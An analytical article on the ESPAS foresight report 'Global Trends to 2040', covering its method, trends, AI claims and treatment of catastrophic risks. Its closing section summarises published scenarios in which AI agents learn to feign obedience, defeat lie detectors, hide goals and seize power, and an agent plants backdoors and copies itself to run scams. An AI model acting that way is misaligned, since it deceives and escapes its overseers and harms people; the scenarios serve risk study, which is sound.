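# The ESPAS report "Global Trends to 2040: Choosing Europe's Future" (2024)

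## The report as published in April 2024

*Global Trends to 2040: Choosing Europe's Future* (2024), by Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, is a report on the changes that EU officials expected to shape Europe up to 2040. Nine EU institutions and bodies produced it through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), their shared network, and addressed it to the leaders who would take office after the European elections of June 2024. It is a work of strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions, and does not claim to predict the future. It covers ten trends and closes with six questions for the new leaders.

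### ESPAS and its earlier reports

ESPAS is an "informal network at service level", according to *The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System* (Bontoux, 2022), a presentation from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. "Service level" means that officials run it, not politicians. ESPAS has nine members. Four are large institutions: the European Parliament, the European Commission, the Council of the EU (through its General Secretariat) and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps. The other five are the EU Institute for Security Studies, the European Investment Bank, the European Court of Auditors and two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the European Committee of the Regions.

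The Parliament started the process by amending the EU's 2010 budget so that the Commission would explore a joint system for identifying long-term trends. Funding of €2 million followed for 2012 to 2014. In a briefing for the Parliament's research service, Réchard (2020) described the ESPAS reports as a European version of the global trends analysis that the US National Intelligence Council has carried out since the end of the 1990s.

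ESPAS publishes a report every five years in the run-up to European elections, according to ESPAS's *At the heart of EU foresight*. Officials want long-term trends in front of them when a new Parliament and Commission set their priorities for the next five years. However, only the reports of April 2019 and April 2024 came out just before an election. The Institute for Security Studies wrote the first report in spring 2012, two years before a vote. ESPAS finished the second in December 2014 and delivered it in March 2015, according to its own history, when the leaders chosen in 2014 were already in office. The first three reports looked to 2030, as their titles in ESPAS's list show, and the fourth looks to 2040. The next is due in early 2029.

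### How the officials wrote it

Six officials, including an editor, formed the final drafting team, and ten more supported them in a wider core team. A steering group of senior officials directed the work, chaired by Stephen Quest, director-general of the Joint Research Centre. The drafters drew on ideas from a network of young officials in the member institutions and from partners outside the EU. The annual conference in November 2022 also helped to gather new ideas for the report. ESPAS called the annual conference on 14 November 2023 a "stepping stone" towards the report because speakers discussed both the trends and the choices that might follow from them.

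The report synthesises published work by EU bodies, international organisations, universities and think tanks. Most of its figures come from these sources, which are cited in the endnotes. A separate ESPAS project supplied examples from horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change that are not yet established trends. The drafters jointly chose the ten topics for their relevance to the EU and state that they did not aim for a deep and complete analysis of any of them.

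ESPAS launched the report at the European Parliament on 15 April 2024. A second edition replaced it later that month. The second edition's note to the reader gives the date of the first edition but does not list the changes.

### Limits and layout

Under its disclaimer, the report does not bind any of the nine institutions and bodies. In the foreword, Quest adds that the report does not predict the future, prescribe policy, take a particular political line or represent the views of any organisation involved. Quoting it as "the EU's position" on a subject would therefore be wrong.

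*Global Trends to 2040* does not follow them consistently. It states, for example, that "the green transformation cannot stop" and that economic security must become part of the EU's foreign and security policy. These statements are effectively recommendations, though they are general and mention no law or budget line.

Each of the ten trend chapters has the same build. A trend here is a long-running, large-scale change that the drafters expect to continue. The energy chapter can serve as the pattern:

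- *What we observe today.* World energy consumption has grown by 1.4% a year since 2012, and fossil fuel use has grown along with renewables.
- *Key uncertainties towards 2040.* A key uncertainty is a question about the trend whose answer by 2040 the drafters leave open. Here the main one is whether enough raw materials will be available at a bearable price, since demand for minerals in clean energy technologies would have to grow sixfold between 2020 and 2040 on a path to net zero.
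- *What this could mean for the EU.* The United States and China may have cheaper gas than Europe for a long time, so cheap renewable energy becomes a matter of competitiveness.
- *On the horizon.* A short box presents one early signal from the horizon scanning, in this case ways of storing energy without batteries.

The report uses its second heading, "key uncertainties", loosely. In the environment chapter, the passage under that heading opens with the remark that environmental projections are perhaps the most firmly established in the report.

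### The ten trends

The table gives the ten trends in the order of the chapters, each with one figure from Noonan and colleagues.

| Trend | Direction | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | From cooperation to competition and friction | Record military spending of USD 2.24 trillion worldwide |
| Economic growth | Costs of security and of the green transition weigh on growth | EU share of world GDP falls from 17.9% in 2021 to about 14.2% by 2040 |
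| Demography | Europe ages and shrinks relative to other continents | 17 million fewer people of working age in the EU by 2040 than in 2023 |
| Environment | Warming and loss of species accelerate | Emissions would have to fall 69% from 2019 levels by 2040 to hold warming to 1.5°C |
| Energy | Renewables grow, but so does fossil fuel use | National climate and energy goals need 80 million km of new or replaced power lines by 2040, as much as the whole existing grid |
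| Equality | Gaps widen within many member states | The richest fifth had 38.2% of EU household income in 2021, the poorest fifth 7.9% |
| Technology | Faster adoption, and technologies that merge | Europe leads in two of ten cross-cutting technologies |
| Health | Rising costs, unequal access and new treatments | Health spending reached 10.9% of EU GDP in 2020 |
| Life and work | Cities grow, jobs and skills change | 82 regions, home to 30% of Europeans, face or risk a lasting loss of skilled people |
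| Democracy | Backsliding continues, with some renewal | A third of the world's population lives under authoritarian rule, 8% in full democracies |

Only the GDP and workforce figures are projections for 2040. The figures for emissions and power lines are what climate goals would require, and "Global Trends to 2040" calls the emission cuts unrealistic on current trends. The other figures describe the present or the recent past, often the early 2020s.

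The report notes in an endnote that Europe's share of world GDP can fall without Europeans becoming poorer. The share falls whenever other economies grow faster. The text dates the military spending to 2023, but the chart beside it stops at 2022, so 2023 is probably a mistake.

"Global Trends to 2040" acknowledges much continuity with the earlier reports, describing the shocks since 2019 as having grown out of trends that ESPAS had already described. It identifies polarisation and fragmentation, between states and within societies, as themes of nearly all ten chapters.

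### Ageing, followed across the chapters

The trends affect one another. This is the first lesson Quest drew in *A Guide to Choosing Europe's Future* (2024), from the Joint Research Centre. He advised leaders to look for "multipliers", developments that make several other trends better or worse at once. Ageing is a good case to follow because it recurs in the report's chapters on demography, work, the economy and health, and in the strategic choices.

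The report starts with demography and projects that the EU's population will change more in make-up than in size. The population peaks at 453 million in 2026 and is still around 450 million in 2040. (An endnote gives a lower United Nations estimate of about 436 million.) But the working-age population falls by 17 million between 2023 and 2040, and by a further ten million by 2050 if the EU keeps its present membership. The old-age dependency ratio, the number of older people relative to the number of working age, could rise from 33% in 2022 to almost 50% by 2040.

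"Global Trends to 2040" expects labour shortages to follow in both high-skilled and low-skilled jobs, and the green transition could make them worse by creating new jobs. Scarcer workers mean higher labour and production costs, which may push prices up permanently. The demography chapter offers a partial remedy in higher labour market participation. If women participated at the level of the three best-performing member states, the EU workforce would include 17.3 million more women by 2040. The same assumption for men adds 8.8 million, bringing the total to about 26 million people, well above the 17 million lost. The report says only that higher participation "could help mitigate" the problem, which is sensible because the total assumes that the whole EU catches up with its three best performers.

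Ageing also strains public finances, because an older population needs more health care, long-term care and pensions while fewer people pay in. Governments already have historically high debts and must also fund defence and climate spending. *Global Trends to 2040* expects a debate about new revenue, such as taxes on digital assets or on the very rich. It also describes a double burden on younger people, who would pay higher social contributions from their wages and later receive smaller pensions relative to those wages. This is the weakest step in the report's argument, because it gives precise population figures but no estimate of how much ageing will add to public spending.

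The last step is the social contract, by which the report means what people can expect from government and how to pay for it. The report also links this to democracy, suggesting that sharing the costs and benefits of change fairly could be the basis for democratic renewal. Immigration will not make up for the shortfall in births, and although enlargement would add people, the candidate countries are ageing too. The EU has limited means to respond because pensions, family policy and most labour market policy belong to the member states. The report therefore closes this line of reasoning by asking the incoming leaders what the EU could do.

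### The six strategic choices

That question is one of six. A strategic choice, in the report's vocabulary, is a question put to EU leaders without a recommended answer. The six fall into five domains, with two under economics:

- **Geopolitics.** How can the EU become a capable global power in an uncertain world, working with partners where it can and alone where it must?
- **Environment.** How can the green transition succeed and also be fair, socially and economically, and what would have to give way?
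- **Economics.** How much economic risk and friction will policymakers accept in return for more geopolitical and technological sovereignty, that is, less dependence on outside powers and companies?
- **Economics.** Does the EU's present economic model still serve its purpose, or does long-term sustainability and wellbeing call for a major overhaul?
- **Technology.** How can EU rules encourage innovation and bring economic benefits while they protect people from harm?
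- **Social solidarity.** How can the EU widen opportunities for everyone, so that societies hold together and support the coming transitions, and how far could social protection weaken anti-democratic tendencies?

Four of these questions are about how to reach a goal that the drafters take for granted. Hardly anyone would argue for an unfair green transition or rules that stifle innovation. The two economic questions are more open, because a leader could reasonably answer "not much" to the first and "it is fine as it is" to the second.

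The introduction refers to "options for consideration", but the final chapter mostly presents trade-offs. Looser limits on state aid help industrial policy now but may damage the single market later. Spending on adapting to climate change leaves less money for preventing it. The report does not weigh one side against the other. It does assume that demands for spending will exceed the money available in the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

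### The scenarios behind "permanent instability"

The report has no scenarios of its own. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, usually presented alongside others based on different stated assumptions. The drafters describe where each trend is heading and list what remains open. In the geopolitics chapter they ask how "these scenarios will unfold", though they have not presented any before that point. In the preceding sentence they write that the world seems destined to live with "permanent instability", and an endnote there refers to the Joint Research Centre's *Reference Foresight Scenarios of the Global Standing of the European Union* (2023).

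That document does contain four scenarios, which more than 100 experts helped develop over two and a half years. A working group from 20 Commission services first listed 49 assumptions about the EU in 2040 in order to challenge them, for instance that the euro would still exist. The group then combined possible developments in areas such as technology, trade and demography into 22 short narratives, and grouped these into four longer ones. Each scenario covers the same seven questions, including which social values dominate, what geopolitical power rests on and how Europe functions.

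The scenarios differ mainly in how far countries cooperate and what they prioritise. In *Storms*, global cooperation has collapsed. Regional blocs guard their resources, the internet has broken up into separate networks, and an ageing EU spends its money on defence, pensions and adaptation to a hotter climate. In *Endgame*, trade flourishes and growth comes before everything else, so companies gain power over governments, inequality widens and ecosystems collapse. In *Struggling synergies*, the world unites against climate change and largely succeeds, but neglects biodiversity, water and mental health, while the EU becomes slow and loses influence. In *Opposing views*, the world splits into a "regenerative alliance" around the EU, the United States and Japan, which puts sustainability ahead of growth, and an "exploitative alliance" of Brazil, Russia, India and China, which does the reverse.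 Warming by 2100 reaches 3°C in *Storms*, 4°C in *Endgame* and 1.5°C in *Struggling synergies*. For *Opposing views*, the main text gives 2°C and the appendix 2.5°C.

The phrase "permanent instability" does not appear in the document, and the content only partly supports it. Conflict is common in three of the four worlds, but *Struggling synergies* is relatively prosperous and has strong multilateral institutions. The Joint Research Centre also explicitly declines to rank the four by likelihood. The conclusion that the world is "destined" for instability may well be right, but it is the drafters' own judgement and the scenarios cannot establish it.

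Scenarios also let policymakers test an option against several possible futures, which a list of trends does not. In June 2022 the Joint Research Centre had participants rate six policy options in each of the four scenarios. One option did reasonably well in all of them, while another was rated positively in *Storms* and very negatively in *Endgame*. The 2024 report gives leaders no way to make that comparison for any of its six choices, although the Joint Research Centre, which the report's chairman ran, already had the tool for it.

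## What the report said about AI and technological sovereignty

Noonan and colleagues discuss AI mainly in two chapters, on technology and on work, and on one page of the strategic choices. Much of what they say is general, such as that AI could raise productivity, help the green transition and change how states conduct diplomacy and war. Three statements are specific enough to check. One cites a foresight report from a Brussels forum, one cites no source, and one cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

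### The "biggest disruptor" and where it came from

Noonan and colleagues write that the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, "could be the biggest disruptor since the EU was founded". They point to its potential impact on skills and education, the economy and the welfare state. Their endnote cites only one source, the report *The Digital World Towards 2040*.

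The claim there is slightly different. According to the European Internet Forum's *The rise of AI & Intelligent Autonomy*, a summary of that report, AI could be the biggest disruptor for Europe since the Second World War. The Forum's reason is that AI, in whatever form, could change the social contract, under which people give up some freedoms and accept government authority in return for order and the protection of their remaining rights. Generative AI is only a step in this argument. The Forum places it on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks as a human does. It expects a period of "Intelligent Autonomy", in which machines work with people semi-autonomously and under some human oversight. It also proposes three markers of progress towards AGI: understanding natural language, reasoning, and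 the widespread availability of two-legged robots. (The last is an odd test, since a machine could do any desk job without legs.)

The ESPAS report keeps the Forum's superlative but omits most of the reasoning. It narrows "AI" to "generative AI" and never uses the term AGI. It also changes the starting date, which makes the claim vaguer. The claim is nearly as strong as the Forum's if the EU's history starts with the founding treaties of the 1950s, but much weaker if it starts in 1993, when the EU took its present name. Neither the Forum's summary nor the ESPAS report compares AI with other candidates, such as the end of the Cold War.

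The endnote's date, 2023, is also puzzling, because the Forum's members probably first saw the finished report in 2024. The European Internet Forum says they saw it at a general assembly that also had the 2023 accounts to approve. According to the Forum's *The Digital World Towards 2040 report*, the project began in early 2023, and the Forum announced a meeting at which the author, Ajit Jaokar of the University of Oxford, would present an interim version to members and ESPAS representatives. The drafters may have worked from that version.

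Three members of the European Parliament founded the European Internet Forum in 2000 to help politicians understand the internet. Parliamentarians still lead it, but its only income is the fees of its business and associate members, according to the Forum's *Political Leadership for Digital Society*. Its statutes bar parliamentarians from the governing board and give candidates proposed by business a majority there. A Qualcomm executive chairs the board, and Microsoft, Cisco, Orange, Vodafone and Telefónica have seats, as do some non-commercial members such as Creative Commons. The Forum's *The driving forces behind our Forum* lists co-founder James Elles as honorary president of ESPAS, and a Forum profile credits him with starting ESPAS in 2010.

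The officials took their boldest sentence on AI from the Forum, which gets some of its funding from technology companies and has personal ties to ESPAS. The Forum states that it takes no positions of its own, and there is no sign that its members dictated the report, but a second, independent source would have helped.

Since then, many people have taken up AI faster than businesses have found ways to profit from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stopped rising. A claim about the period up to 2040 could still hold, but the largest disruption, if it comes, is still ahead for most companies.

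### A "peer" towards 2040

In its technology chapter, "Global Trends to 2040" also predicts that more data will speed up the development of generative AI, which "towards 2040 could be a peer in human collaboration". It neither cites a source nor defines "peer". The idea resembles the Forum's "Intelligent Autonomy", though the report does not make the connection. Nine pages later, a horizon-scanning box on "digital co-workers" gives some explanation, describing AI as a teammate that helps a group coordinate, share knowledge and make decisions. The box also mentions preliminary research suggesting that people find work with another human more motivating and meaningful.

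The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected to the sentence soon after the June 2024 elections. In *Future-Proofing Europe*, it gave two reasons for thinking the drafters had underestimated AI. First, AI might reach "peer" ability well before 2040, depending on the definition. Second, generative AI is only one part of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. The Centre already saw early signs of long-term planning and autonomous decision-making, and wanted policymakers to prepare for the abilities AI might gain in the coming years as well as the adoption of existing ones.

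The Centre was right about the timing. By December 2026, AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some of their research results come from working closely with people. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Anthropic's model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and two years of expert review had missed it. This is a peer's work by most meanings of the word, and it came about fourteen years early.

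*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested the reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

The Centre's second objection has held up less well, because today's agents run on the same models that write text and code. Generative AI, as the drafters called it, has turned out to be the route to general AI. Their choice of words still matters for policy, because a leader who thinks of AI as a producer of content will prepare for disinformation and may overlook software that takes actions.

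### Jobs at risk, and a projection without disruption

On employment, *Global Trends to 2040* cites an IMF study from January 2024. Around 40% of workers worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are in jobs that the report describes as highly exposed to AI. AI could replace these workers or help them get more done, and the report warns that estimates of jobs lost and gained vary widely. It adds that semi-skilled workers have so far lost more jobs than people at the top or bottom of the skills scale.

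The next page shows job projections from a 2019 European Commission study, which use real data up to 2016 and extend to 2030, ten years short of 2040. Employment grows mainly in occupations that require higher education and knowledge of information technology, though elementary jobs such as cleaning also grow. According to the caption, the projections assume "no significant disruption by new technologies". Ten pages earlier, however, the report suggests that generative AI could be the biggest disruptor in the EU's history. The report itself therefore gives reason to doubt the assumption, so the projections are not a reliable forecast of AI's effect on work.

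Some effects may now be visible. Revelio Labs (October 2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing alone does not prove that chatbots caused it. In Europe, some of the discussion has moved to individual industries. The European Banking Federation (2026) published an assessment of generative AI in banking, telecommunications and the audiovisual sector, which also covers agreements between employers and unions.

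### The table of ten technologies

Most of the report's evidence on Europe's technological position is in one chart from the consultancy McKinsey. It covers ten "transversal" technologies, meaning ones that many industries can use. Each score starts from ratios. McKinsey divided Europe's figure by that of the leading region, or of the second-best region where Europe itself leads. If Europe issues 200,000 automation patents a year and the United States 400,000, the ratio is 0.5. McKinsey then averaged the ratios within three stages:

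- *Innovation:* publications, patents and venture capital.
- *Production:* the market share, market value and funding of the top ten companies.
- *Adoption:* public investment, use per head and share of the end market.

The final score is the average of the stages for which there are data.

| Technology | Examples | Europe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Next-generation materials | Nanomaterials, composites | 1.3 |
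| Clean technology | Solar, wind, nuclear, electric vehicles | 1.0 |
| Automation | Industrial robots, 3D printing | 0.8 |
| Connectivity | 5G, connected devices | 0.6 |
| Biotechnology | Biomolecules, biocomputing | 0.6 |
| Next-generation computing | Quantum computing | 0.5 |
| Applied AI | Language processing, computer vision | 0.4 |
| Trust architecture | Blockchain, cybersecurity | 0.4 |
| Distributed infrastructure | Cloud and edge computing | 0.3 |
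| Future of programming | Software that needs little or no hand-written code | 0.2 |

The score of 0.4 for applied AI means that Europe reached, on average, 40% of the leader's level, not that European AI was 40% as good. The average can also hide large differences between the measures. Suppose, as an invented example, that Europe published 80 papers for every 100 in the leading region, filed 30 patents for every 100 and raised €10 of venture capital for every €100. Its innovation score would be (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.4.

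According to the chart's title, Europe "leads on two" of the ten fields, but the chart shows a clear lead only in materials. Clean technology scores 1.0, which means parity with the best competitor, so the count of two is correct only if "leads" includes ties. *Global Trends to 2040* also states in its main text that "the EU" leads in two fields, although the chart covers Europe.

A larger problem is that McKinsey's source dates from 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its entry for applied AI includes speech technology and the automation of routine office processes but not generative AI. "Global Trends to 2040" nevertheless uses the word "currently" when describing the chart. The 0.4 is a fair summary of an earlier generation of AI, but it cannot show where Europe stood in generative AI when the report came out.

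Later figures suggest a similar gap between research and business. According to the European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, Europe produced 21% of the world's research papers on generative AI, more than 3,000 in 2023, and ranked second. But the EU's share of patent filings was 2%. These shares of world totals cannot be placed on McKinsey's scale, but they show that Europe's problem was not a lack of research.

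Lower investment explains part of the gap. Noonan and colleagues report that US companies accounted for over 42% of research spending by the world's 2,500 largest corporate investors, against 17.8% for Chinese companies and 17.5% for EU ones, although EU companies' spending grew faster than that of US companies in 2022. In deep tech, which builds new products on advanced science and engineering, the United States provided more than 60% of funding, Europe 14% and China 12%. Total public and private research spending was 2.2% of GDP in the EU and 3.4% in the United States, according to slides from the European Commission (2024). The EU's target is 3%.

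### Sovereignty as an economic question

Technological sovereignty is the EU's ability to develop, obtain and govern critical technologies on its own terms. "Global Trends to 2040" does not define the term and uses it only in the strategic choice about weighing it against economic risk, which appears under economics.

This placement has some logic, because a government that insists on a European supplier may pay more or get a worse product. But the pages leading up to the question deal with trade, state aid and net-zero industries and do not mention AI, chips or cloud computing. Global Trends to 2040 warns in its technology chapter that private companies will develop, own and control technologies that work like infrastructure, which will create new dependencies on "Big Tech". The technology page of the strategic choices includes a more practical version of the sovereignty question, which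 is whether the EU should pick European champions in specific sectors. A leader would have to put these passages together to see what was at stake in AI.

The EU has traditionally relied on its rules to make up for some of this dependence. Foreign companies want to sell in the Single Market, so EU rules can shape products and laws abroad, which is known as the "Brussels effect". *Global Trends to 2040* judges that this influence "may be waning", though it gives no measure of the decline. It notes that China is strengthening its presence in international standards bodies and supplying 5G equipment abroad, while the United States attracts investors with lighter rules.

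"Global Trends to 2040" praises the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which govern large online platforms, as evidence that Europe can still regulate quickly. It doesn't mention the AI Act. The omission is strange because Parliament had approved the law in March 2024, the Council gave its final approval in May, and the law would test the report's own strategic choice on technology. The European Internet Forum did discuss the Act in its summary.

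### Does protection hold back innovation?

The technology page describes a balance between promoting new technology and protecting society from its risks. The Centre for Future Generations disagrees, arguing that the report "misdiagnosed why Europe is falling behind". It thinks Europe's main problem is a lack of scale and ambition. As a contrast, it cites the US space programme, which it says was buying every integrated circuit in the world in 1962 and so created the conditions for Silicon Valley. The Centre also argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and create demand. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, for example, created the early market that helped bring down the cost of solar panels. The Centre concedes that rules can also do harm, and cites the EU's restrictions on genetically modified food. It also criticises the report's treatment of biotechnology and neurotechnology.

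The two examples support the case for scale better than the case for rules. NASA was a customer, and the German law worked by creating demand for a product, not by making it safer. Neither shows that safety rules for AI would encourage innovation. *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers a more relevant argument that businesses hold back from AI because they doubt its reliability and safety. If so, rules that make AI more trustworthy could speed up adoption. This is plausible but would need evidence from companies.

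The Centre's criticism is also somewhat unfair. "Global Trends to 2040" attributes Europe's position to a fragmented market and limited venture capital, which are problems of scale, rather than to regulation, and it calls the rules "just one aspect" of a successful innovation system. The two sides also share evidence, since ESPAS cites McKinsey work that the Centre's foresight lead, Jakob Graabak, helped to write, as the Centre discloses. The remaining dispute is mostly about framing, which matters because a leader who believes in a trade-off will look for rules to cut.

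Companies stand to gain from that belief. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, describes a leaked Google memo on how to "reset the political narrative" around proposed EU digital rules. Google also funded a think tank report that estimated the rules would eliminate two million jobs. None of this shows that lobbying shaped the ESPAS report, which favoured both innovation and protection.

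### What the EU has done since

The EU has since increased public investment in AI and made a plan to loosen its rules. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission proposed to mobilise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. It also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. These plans partly answer the sovereignty question, because they show that the Commission was willing to spend public money on capacity inside Europe.

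They are also close to what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for in *RAISE the bar*, its submission on an EU initiative for AI in science. The Centre argued that Europe must develop its own general-purpose AI to stay competitive. It recommended concentrating talent and computing power in dedicated facilities, alongside more decentralised research.

On regulation, the Commission moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing digital laws that would, among other things, delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, called the plans an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights and alleged that they resulted largely from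 lobbying by big technology companies. The Centre for Future Generations had advised the EU not to worry about reducing its regulatory activity.

These measures fit the diagnosis in the ESPAS report, but they may not have come from it, because the diagnosis was common in Brussels by then. The Council of the EU also wrote in a 2025 text that a fragmented Single Market keeps European companies from growing, and cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness and Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the Single Market.

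New computing centres alone would not make the EU sovereign in AI, because they need advanced chips. The European Commission put the EU's share of world semiconductor revenue at only 9.8%. The gigafactories could therefore reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies but leave it dependent on foreign chipmakers.

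## How the report treated catastrophic risks

The technology chapter also contains the report's only sentence on AI as a cause of catastrophe: "An extreme risk is of AI 'taking over' and provoking real life catastrophes." This seems to describe a catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event that would do severe harm on a continental or global scale. Noonan and colleagues do not explain what "taking over" would involve. It could mean that an AI system escapes its operators' control, or that people gradually hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. "Extreme" could also mean either that the outcome would be very bad or that it is very unlikely.

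### What surrounds the sentence

The sentence is the second in a paragraph on the "unquantified potential downsides" of new technology. The paragraph then covers misuse by malign actors and the danger that people will find it harder to tell what is true, which would weaken trust in society and democracy. It ends with the claim that the digital sector uses 5–9% of the world's electricity, which is the paragraph's only figure and the only claim with an endnote.

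The report returns to some of these concerns later, but not to AI "taking over". The democracy chapter mentions the misuse of AI together with "truth decay", citing the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The health chapter says that criminals target health services with ransomware, citing the EU's cybersecurity agency. The technology page of the strategic choices includes questions about what lawmakers should regulate, how, and who should do it, but the only legal protection it names is the right to privacy. Its final question refers to "potential harms", which could mean anything from online fraud to the loss of human control.

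"Global Trends to 2040" mentions that some people worry about an AI takeover, but not who they are, how a takeover could happen, how likely it is, when it might come or what the EU could do about it.

### How the other grave risks compare

The table applies the same tests to four other risks in *Global Trends to 2040*.

| Risk | Source | Cause | Likelihood | Timing | In the strategic choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
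| AI "taking over" | None | None | None | None | Only as "potential harms" |
| Climate tipping points | Article in *Science* | Warming | Much higher at 1.5–2°C | No year | Not by name, but the green transition is |
| Another pandemic | Article on preparedness | Urban growth, climate change | "Ever-present" and rising | Next couple of decades | No |
| War and hybrid attack | Data on military spending | Rivalry between powers | Armed conflicts "on the rise" | Already happening | Yes, under defence |
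| Unconstitutional change of government | None | Polarisation, attacks on institutions | "Remote possibility" | No year | Partly, under social protection |

"Global Trends to 2040" is strongest on climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that people cannot reverse. It puts present warming at 1.2°C, the lower end of the uncertainty range for several of these thresholds, so the world may already have crossed some of them, though it probably hasn't. At 1.5°C to 2°C the risk becomes much greater, and one change could set off others in a "tipping cascade".

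The report also covers a disputed risk briefly. Some scientists believe that species loss has its own tipping points. The report calls this idea "more controversial", describes in one sentence what might happen, and cites one paper in favour and one against. The drafters could have treated AI the same way.

The passages on war are less precise. They give figures for military spending but do not estimate the chance of a war involving the EU. The report gives no figure for hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and cites no separate source for them. However, the geopolitics page of the strategic choices discusses gaps in Europe's defences and the spending needed to fill them.

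The closest comparison with AI is an unconstitutional change of government in a member state or a core ally. The drafters also cite no source for this risk and consider it remote. Yet they explain how it might come about and say that it would have serious consequences for the EU's partnerships and internal governance. They justify raising it by saying that recent history shows the value of "addressing even the most unwanted outcomes", a reason that applies equally well to AI.

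The report's health chapter calls better preparedness for another pandemic "essential", but surprisingly, none of the six strategic choices concerns pandemics. The lack of follow-up on AI is therefore partly a weakness of the report as a whole.

### The argument for preparing early

Noonan and colleagues argue for preparedness in three places. In the health chapter, they call the cost of early warning systems and stocks of medicine "trivial" compared with the economic damage of a pandemic. In the final chapter, they warn of "false economies", where avoiding a cost now leads to a larger one later. In the conclusion, they add that when leaders delay a difficult decision, the problem tends to grow and they become less able to influence it.

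The first point is that governments can compare costs without an exact forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning system costs €1 billion a year and would prevent €100 billion of damage in a pandemic. It pays for itself if the chance of a pandemic is above 1% a year. Governments need only good reason to think the chance is higher than that, and some idea of how much damage the system would prevent. For pandemics, they can draw on the experience of 2020 to estimate the damage.

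The report never applies this argument to AI. Its examples of false economies are defence, the green transition, and social and health services. It describes technology policy as a balance between innovation and protection, which suggests that protection limits innovation. But the argument about delay fits AI well. The technology chapter notes that technology is developing faster and legislation takes time to adapt, which is a reason to start early.

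The cost argument is harder to apply to AI, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate what a given measure would prevent. The argument is strongest for cheap measures, such as testing new models and collecting reports of incidents. Without further evidence, it gives much less support to expensive ones, such as halting development.

The Centre for Future Generations read the preparedness argument more generously, quoting the sentence on pandemic stocks as part of a case for anticipating the risks of new technology. This extension is reasonable, but "Global Trends to 2040" does not make it. The Centre also wrote that ESPAS recognised "unprecedented systemic risks" from AI, which reads a lot into one sentence of the report.

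### Engineered pathogens and neurotechnology

The Centre for Future Generations also argued that the report left out two important subjects. The first is pandemics caused deliberately or accidentally by engineered pathogens. The Centre pointed to gene editing and home genetic kits, which make it easier to create dangerous organisms, and cited warnings from a bipartisan committee of the US Congress and biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Attackers could spread such a pathogen quickly by releasing it at major airports.

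The report's text supports this criticism. The health chapter covers diseases that spread from animals, resistance to antibiotics and ancient viruses in melting permafrost, but not engineered pathogens. The report presents biotechnology mostly as an opportunity. Just before the paragraph on the dangers of technology, it says better data could help to produce "synthetic life forms". The line about malign actors could cover an engineered virus, but it doesn't name any technology.

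According to the Centre's summary earlier in the same article, the report highlights the need to reduce "risks such as engineered pandemics", but the report contains no such passage.

The second subject is neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or influence the brain. The Centre fears that attackers could steal brain data or manipulate people's thoughts, that armies could connect soldiers to weapons, and that governments could use brain scans to enforce conformity. The Centre acknowledges that the report touches on neuroscience. The health chapter has one sentence on it, which says human enhancement raises "deep ethical and philosophical questions". The report does not discuss devices or brain data, even in its question about the future limits of privacy.

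This omission is less serious. Most of these harms would affect individuals, and only mass control of a population would come close to a catastrophe. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, could kill people on every continent, and the preparations the report recommends would also help against it.

### What a fuller treatment looks like

The report had no scenarios, so it could not show how a takeover might unfold. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that show this. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

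In *Plateau*, AI reaches technical limits. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate. *Diplomacy* and *Arms race* are about how states respond, and in *Take-off* AI improves itself ever faster. Humans permanently lose control in only one of the ten endings, which is in *Take-off*.

In this scenario, companies use AI agents to automate their own research, and each generation of models helps to build the next. Training rewards the agents for completing difficult tasks and for pleasing their evaluators, so they learn to appear obedient. In late 2027 a few researchers become suspicious because the systems seem too perfect. Their "lie detectors" depend on older models that may also have learned to appear obedient, and executives dismiss the concern because progress is fast. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations and humans merely approve their recommendations. Two years later the systems, which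 had hidden goals of their own, kill or blackmail political and business leaders and take over.

*Diplomacy* includes a smaller loss of control. An agent called Nova plants hidden access points in its developer's systems while helping to secure them. When a user later asks it for quick profits from cryptocurrency, it copies itself to rented servers, and the copies collect about $140,000 through scams and theft. The developer and the US authorities shut them down, and the scare pushes governments to cooperate. In *Take-off*, terrorists also use an AI model to design a virus and release it at an airport, the kind of attack that the ESPAS report left out.

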